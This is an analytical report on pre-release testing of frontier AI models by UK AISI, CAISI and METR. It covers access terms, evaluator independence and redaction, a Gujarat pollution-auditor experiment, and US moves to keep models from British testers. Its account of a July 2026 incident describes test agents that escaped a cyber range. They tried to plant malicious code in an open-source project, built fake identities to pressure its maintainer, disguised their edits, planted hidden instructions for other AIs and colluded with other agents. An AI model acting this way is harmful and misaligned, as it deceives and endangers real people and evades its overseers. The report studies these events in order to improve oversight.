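In January 2026 a British minister, Narayan, refused to say which models UK AISI had been able to test. The questioner noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test or on access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

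There are sensible reasons for some of this secrecy. News that an institute is testing a model could reveal an unannounced launch, and a detailed report on a broken safeguard could help others break it. But the minister's answer also covered models already on sale, which had no launch to reveal, and a yes or no for each company would not have disclosed any test methods.

The public often learns about a test only when the developer mentions it. If nothing is published about a model, people outside government can't tell whether the institute tested it and kept the results private, the institute had no time to test it, or the developer never offered access.

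The British government has published general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025. They deal with matters such as public services and investment as well as AI security, and do not set out the terms of a model test. Among the things that remain out of public view are:

- the full terms of the testing agreements, including what either side can do if the other fails to cooperate
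- a complete list of the models that each institute has tested before release
- the length and depth of access for most of those tests
- the results of most of CAISI's first 40 evaluations, and what the developers did about them
- the White House framework, and the hacking benchmark that decides which models it covers

The Congressional Research Service made a similar criticism of the 2024 agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. The May 2026 agreements brought in more developers, but NIST's announcement of them contains no commitment to publish results.

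### The case for voluntary agreements

The best argument for the voluntary agreements is that they have quickly produced a great deal of testing, including tests of models not yet on sale.

Developers also know their own models best, so they can tell testers which settings to use, what their own staff found and where the safeguards are weakest. Such help can prevent mistakes like the one in the first Japanese test of GLM-5.3. A law could force a reluctant company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make its engineers help the testers.

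In return, the developers get help from government testers, who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company's staff don't, and who can warn a company about a flaw before criminals find it. In the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI and OpenAI both wanted the flaw fixed, and OpenAI fixed it in a day. If a report of a flaw had been the first step towards a fine, OpenAI's lawyers might have wanted to review it before the engineers saw it, which could have delayed the fix.

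Agreements are also quicker to change than laws. CAISI renegotiated its first two within two years, and NIST says the current ones are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. This flexibility can also work against testers, because a company and a government that both want less testing can agree to it without a vote in Parliament or Congress.

Supporters make a broader case for self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the September pact in many ways a positive step, but one that left questions about AI governance unanswered. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to "get into" them. The work of 2025 only partly supports this argument. Outsiders found serious flaws that the companies had missed, but they had a lot of help from the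 companies.

The claim that compulsion would damage trust is plausible but hard to check, because governments have little experience of compulsory model testing. The EU's medicines sampling programme offers some evidence against it, since companies cooperate even though inspectors don't need their consent. However, a medicines company needs a licence to sell its product, so it has a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. An AI developer that needs no licence has less to lose by doing the minimum.

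The present agreements also involve some pressure. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive described the agreements with CAISI as political insurance for companies' customers. Any such insurance is limited, because the Defense Department had formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March, even though the company had been one of CAISI's first two partners.

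A developer may cooperate with government testers because it trusts them, or because it fears what another part of the government could do. Both motives can produce the same access for a while, but a developer that cooperates out of fear has more reason to hide a problem when a test goes badly.

A voluntary system's greatest weakness is that it may miss the developers who most need testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Microsoft, which already has voluntary agreements with both institutes, called in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before their release.

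## How much of the test does the developer still control?

A developer that has granted access can still influence who tests its model, how long they have, what they may know and how much of the result the public can read. Each of these controls can shift a result even when everyone is honest. METR's reports are useful evidence because METR often states the terms it worked under.

### Choosing the evaluator

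In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

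Anthropic wrote these criteria and chose the evaluators itself. Suppose five competent evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident with a model at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%. The developer talks to all five and picks the one whose reasoning it finds most convincing. People tend to be convinced by reasoning like their own, so a developer that puts the risk at 2% may well pick the evaluator who also puts it at 2%. The public then hears 2% from an independent expert, although the five estimates average 6%.

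Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law, and the bank can't end the arrangement.

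Social ties probably matter most when a friendly reading of the evidence is as reasonable as a hostile one. They have not stopped METR from reaching unwelcome conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

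Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the workforce could disagree with them.

### Time and the choice of version

Short tests tend to err in the developer's favour. Testers who run out of time may miss something the model can do, or a way around its filters, but they are unlikely to credit it with an ability it lacks. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and warned in its report that more thorough testing would probably reveal more.

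The UK's AI Security Institute has said that testing rigorously on tight timelines is a key challenge, particularly before a release. Its early approach was to run light, automated tests first and to test in more depth only if the results were concerning or surprising. The institute acknowledged that the light tests have low accuracy and may not show the full extent of a model's capabilities.

The order of the tests therefore matters. If light tests detect 60% of dangerous abilities and thorough tests detect 90% of the abilities they examine, testers who use the thorough tests only after a warning from the light ones will find 54% (0.60 × 0.90). They would find 90% by running the thorough tests on every model, but they can't do that if the developer gives them five days instead of five weeks.

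A developer can weaken a test without meaning to. For example, it may move its launch forward because a rival announced a new model, and then give the testers only the days that are left.

The developer also decides which version to supply and sets the cutoff date for the evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the risks from the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. The evidence was almost four months old by then, so even a correct finding about those models might no longer describe the ones in use.

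Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that build them. All four had the same assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March, which makes it harder for any one company to pick a flattering moment.

### Permitted tests and background information

An evaluator who can run a model can discover a problem that its developer has never considered, while one who receives only the developer's written argument is more likely to find mistakes in that argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a written argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

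Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case about misalignment, one of which is that the company has considered enough of the ways a disaster could happen. A reviewer could examine the other seven closely and still overlook a danger missing from the company's list.

The industry's idea of outside testing can similarly narrow assessors' work. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees three functions for outside assessors: confirming that a developer's tests are sound, checking its claims with independent methods, and adding to its testing capacity. An assessor who does only the first depends on the developer's choice of what to test.

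Developers also choose what background information to provide. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided the full report, written answers to METR's questions, interviews with key employees and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The critique probably helped a good deal, because the company's own sceptics may know where its argument is weak. In a later review, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

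Such material can steer an evaluator even if every document is accurate. The company decides which employees are "key", and those employees decide which facts are relevant. For example, an engineer who thinks a strange result was a measurement error may not mention it.

Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what its records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth case.

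Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. If METR had asked only for a summary of the known incidents, Anthropic could have answered truthfully and still left one out.

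### Confidentiality and approval before publication

METR's published terms range from full approval by the developer to a limited right to remove secrets. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, an example of full approval, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

A developer with the right to approve a report can change it without removing any facts. After the same test, an evaluator may be able to write truthfully either "We found no evidence that the model can do this" or "We could not rule out that the model can do this." If the developer suggests the first wording, an evaluator who wants to finish the report has no strong reason to refuse.

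Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the misalignment review of October 2026, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

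Some of this judgement rested on evidence that outsiders can't read. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR told readers this even though it made Anthropic look worse, but they have to trust METR on how much weaker the monitoring is.

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time the company could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing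 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A detailed account of how one company doubled the speed of its research could help its rivals do the same. This is a serious reason for redaction, since faster progress is one of METR's and Anthropic's worries. But as METR's access deepened, its evidence included more secrets, so the public could read a smaller share of it. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

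The effect on public understanding can be large even when nobody publishes a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

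METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers of the public version might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but not all the evidence for it.

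Evaluators help readers by disclosing what has changed between reviews. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic then produced a revised version dated 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers could then see whether METR had softened its view or Anthropic had improved its argument.

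If a developer lets an evaluator publish its conclusions but not its evidence, other researchers can't judge whether the conclusions follow, even if the evaluator is honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that safety standards can't develop if they depend on opaque judgement. A financial auditor's "pass" is informative because accountants largely agree on what it means. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, so other researchers need to see the evidence.

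METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so another team might have read it differently. 春夏冬 reported that the terms announced in October 2026 give Anthropic no veto over METR's published risk analysis. However, the company can still withhold the evidence others would need to check METR's conclusions.

### Payment, free computing and the next invitation

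METR says its practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund UK AISI. Concordia AI's fee from DeepSeek was fixed in advance, so it could not depend on the findings.

Free use of a developer's models can bias an evaluator's work in less obvious ways than a fee. Suppose an evaluator has $50,000 and a full set of long hacking tests costs $40,000 per model, so it can afford to test only one. If a developer offers free use of its models, the evaluator will probably test those models more often than anyone else's. Its staff will get to know them better, and its tests may gradually become better suited to them.

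A limit on computing can also make a model look less capable. A model that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the credits cover only one attempt, the evaluator has a 90% chance of recording a failure.

The hope of another invitation affects publicly funded evaluators as well. Imagine an evaluator that expects to test ten more of a developer's models. It believes that a blunt report would reduce its chance of keeping access from 95% to 80%. The blunt wording then costs it an expected 1.5 tests:

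10 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5

An evaluator who cares only about public safety might choose milder wording to protect those tests, and might be right to do so. The bias is hard to measure because a softened sentence looks like any other cautious sentence.

Permanent access should reduce this pressure, since the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a new invitation with every model. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access and asked other companies to do the same. Gyges objected that the company could revoke that access at any time. How much the pressure eases depends on how much breaking a public promise would hurt Anthropic's reputation or other interests.

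### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

The best evidence that evaluators can resist these pressures comes from a UK AISI test that went wrong in July 2026. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises, using seven models in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* describes how some of the AI agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

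| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer rejected the code.

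The agent also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

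Developer-granted access made this discovery possible. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI could switch off the developers' filters against hacking. It also allowed the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Neither model was on sale in the form UK AISI tested, and the filters on an ordinary account might have stopped the exercise before any agent reached the maintainer.

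The same conditions make the numbers hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution within the rules. UK AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It could not determine when, or to what extent, the agents' behaviour reflected awareness that they were dealing with the real world. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

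The report was damaging to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose cooperation UK AISI needs for future tests, and to UK AISI itself. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement. Its monitoring had not been designed for watching evaluations as they ran. The institute planned to tighten network controls, monitor evaluations live, and have METR review the incident independently.

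This is strong evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill and still publish bad news about its models, but weaker evidence that it would publish bad news that is easier to keep private. GitHub, which hosts the project, and several outsiders had to learn about the attack anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported their own incidents, so another one may have done less harm to the evaluator's relationship with the developer. A disappointing test score involves no outside victims, and an evaluator could leave it out of a report without anyone noticing.

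### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about conflicts of interest. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many industrial plants there had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

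The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
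- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also measured chimney emissions at plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if they were genuine.

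Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came largely from the system itself.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate information.

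These numbers don't show what the same changes would do for AI testing. Many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting false readings, and there is no comparable evidence against METR or the government institutes. If AI evaluators are already mostly truthful, there would be less misreporting to correct.

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires evaluators, much as the EMA uses companies' annual fees to pay for medicines testing. The fund could also buy computing, so evaluators would not need free credits.

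Assigning evaluators at random is harder, because it requires a pool of qualified ones. Few organisations can test the hacking or biological abilities of the best models, and fewer still have staff with clearance for secret material. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Even so, a random choice among three qualified evaluators would prevent a developer from always picking the one that shares its views.

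Back-checks would work well for some questions. Institutes can already run them on open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to give a second team access. If the evidence is confidential, a second evaluator could read the same unredacted files and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. That would address part of Cotra's objection, although the public still could not check either evaluator.

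Evaluators can be paid for accuracy only if there is a correct answer to compare their results with. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, in the same units and against the same legal limit, but nobody can look up the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Evaluators could instead be tested regularly on models with a known, planted flaw, as in the auditing games. A fund could then give more work to those who find the flaws. This would reward skill at finding planted flaws, which may not be the same as skill at finding natural ones.

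The experiment can't show which of its changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. The researchers also changed who chose and paid the auditors in a place where audits were already compulsory and the regulator could punish plants that polluted too much. Unless the law required the test, an AI developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could decline to take part.

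## What happens when a model is withheld from the testers?

UK AISI has no legal right of access to models, so it can do little when a developer or the US government withholds one. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. The White House reportedly reversed the request in October. Nobody has fully explained these decisions, and it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

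### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US government had already shown that it could decide who used an American model. In June, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a Commerce Department directive, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called "rare". About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, DW reported. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

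The administration also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. By August, the two companies reportedly needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

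British testers could still work with Anthropic's models that summer. Although Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, UK AISI used it in the July exercise in which an agent attacked an open-source project. Anthropic also included the institute's hacking tests in Claude Opus 5's system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

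On 1 September Anthropic released one model under two names, as its *System Card* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with filters that block risky work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

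UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Financial Times broke the story and reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

Two days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested Astra before the public could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", which means it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. So dangerous hacking ability alone can't explain why the institute received Astra and not Mythos 5.1.

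Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) asked why Anthropic had treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5, which the institute had tested despite similar restrictions.

The US government may have already asked Anthropic to wait, which would fit the wording of the announcement. Or the July incident may have made Anthropic more cautious. The company paused some external hacking evaluations afterward and tightened its containment and monitoring, but METR still tested Mythos 5.1 and contractors still attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

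UK AISI had a particular reason to want this model, because it had found serious misbehaviour in the model's predecessor a few weeks earlier. Ticong reported that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. With early access, UK AISI could have repeated a contained version of its July exercise and checked whether the new model behaved better there too.

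The institute continued to study the older model, Mythos 5. On 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described simulated repeats of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from several developers, but their abstract does not name Mythos 5.1.

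### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

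A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find unknown flaws is useful to whoever has it first, and US agencies could use the extra time to repair their own systems. Each additional tester is also another place the model could leak from. But the delay gives British agencies less time to prepare their defences.

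The official also said that companies had to wait "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". This account is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra, unless the US government had finished its review of Astra first. Neither government has said whether it had done so.

It is also unclear when the White House made the request. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) said the request had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. However, Politico's report came 23 days after the model's release and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Politico relied on the US official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

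*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September. If so, Opus 5.5 would be the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from the institute, but the company did not confirm this.

A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and UK AISI must wait for a 25-day US review to end, it has five days left, too few for its standard tests. If both governments could start on the first day, UK AISI would have time for its standard tests and some deeper ones.

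### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to Butcher's summary, the administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Politico's September report had concerned only Anthropic and OpenAI.

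The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), made the narrower claim that American developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On that reading, the White House only removed an obstacle, and each developer could still refuse access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Narayan said that the institute would keep its access to models before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

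There is little public evidence of what happened after that. By late November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, again only to vetted organisations. Security teams could by then apply to use Mythos 5.1 as well, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That document does not mention UK AISI, but the institute may have received one or both models without a public announcement. The British government confirmed the test of Astra, but in January it had refused to say which models the institute had been able to test.

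| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not confirmed |
| Mythos 5.2 | By late November | Not confirmed |

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

An earlier dispute concerned late access. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Critics objected that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it and other companies had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

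Google replied that it was honouring those commitments, and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. Its statement gave no date for UK AISI's test, but the critics' concern was timing. A test in April could still have found a flaw, but people would already have been using the model for weeks.

The Seoul commitments only partly supported the critics. Under the commitments, companies were to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including by independent testers and the companies' home governments. Google is a US company, so the text gave UK AISI no clear right to see the model first.

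The 2025 dispute was about a developer's timing, and no government was reported to have intervened. In each case, the institute had no deadline it could enforce.

### Two parties that can refuse

To test an unreleased American model, UK AISI needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its money and expertise make it a useful partner, but they don't oblige anyone to give it a model.

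The US government issued a formal directive in June and made a request in September. The companies could in principle have refused the request, but after Anthropic lost the use of two models in June, refusing would have looked commercially risky. UK AISI had no comparable way to put pressure on the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

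UK AISI is in some ways freer to test Chinese open-weight models than closed American ones, because the Chinese government can't take back weights that the institute has already downloaded.

### Why buying the model was not an alternative

UK AISI could have bought access to Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but it could not have measured the model's full hacking ability that way because Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's traffic. A probe on the model's activations first flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate AI model then reviews the flagged conversations and determines whether to block them, based partly on the probe's output.

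On most interfaces, Anthropic passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who gave Fable 5.1 a series of hacking tasks would therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the two performed nearly identically on such tasks, and did not report separate hacking results for Fable 5.1.

The restricted model could differ greatly from the unrestricted one. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, in a version missing some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. An outside tester with only a Fable 5.1 account could not have checked the result for Mythos 5.1.

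Enterprise customers could also buy Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans software for flaws and suggests repairs, so a tester could learn how well the model does that job, but not how it would respond to a request to attack a network.

The remaining option was to apply for vetted access. Anthropic would then have decided whether to give its own examiner access, possibly with the US government's approval. The institute would also have been applying after the release, too late to find problems for Anthropic to fix beforehand.

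### How a medicine differs

A medicines inspector can sample a product wherever it is lawfully sold in the inspector's own country. If the maker supplies it only to hospitals, the inspector can sample it at a hospital pharmacy. A foreign government can't prevent the test by asking the maker to withhold packs from the laboratory, because the packs are already in the country.

But the inspector's power would not have solved the whole problem of Mythos 5.1. It applies only within the inspector's country, so a Danish inspector cannot collect tablets that are sold only in the United States. Market sampling also doesn't entitle the inspector to a medicine that is not yet on sale. Before a medicine can be sold, regulators assess the maker's evidence, and a company that withholds it does not get a licence. Anthropic did not need such a licence to put Fable 5.1 on general sale, so it could leave UK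 AISI out without delaying the launch.

Borders also protect people less from a dangerous model than from a bad medicine. A tablet sold only in the United States is unlikely to hurt a patient in Britain, but someone who stole Mythos 5.1 could use it against British networks from anywhere. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

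## Is the model that was tested the model people use?

The tested model is often different from the one people use, though both can have the same name. An evaluator may test an unfinished version with its safeguards off, while customers use a finished version behind filters and standing instructions.

A name such as "Claude Opus 5.5" doesn't identify the exact weights, filters or instructions behind a particular answer, and the developer can change any of them overnight. A pack of tablets, by contrast, has a batch number, so the manufacturer knows which packs to recall if a laboratory finds a fault. It also has a seal, which, if intact, is evidence that nobody has changed the contents since the pack left the factory.

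### How the versions come apart

The tested model can have different weights from the one people use, because a developer may give testers an early checkpoint and then continue training. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that completed "Cooling Tower", a hacking exercise no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Anyone who relied on results from an earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

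Developers also update models after release without changing their names. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model excessively flattering. A test run in March would not have covered that version.

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a company can run the 4-bit version on fewer chips. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, and the rounding changes some of the model's answers.

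A company can also change the system around a model without changing the model's weights. One way is routing, which sends different requests to different models. Anthropic, for example, routes some of Fable 5.1's traffic to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), similar safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched in June 2026.

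System prompts and tools also affect what a model does. A company's instructions can make a model refuse a subject it would otherwise discuss. A model that could only describe an attack in text may be able to carry it out when given a browser and a command line. Even a small change in settings can alter a result, as Japanese testers found when GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold.

One report may cover several configurations of a model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. For simulated influence campaigns, the company used a variant with reduced safety training. Such results overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

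### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

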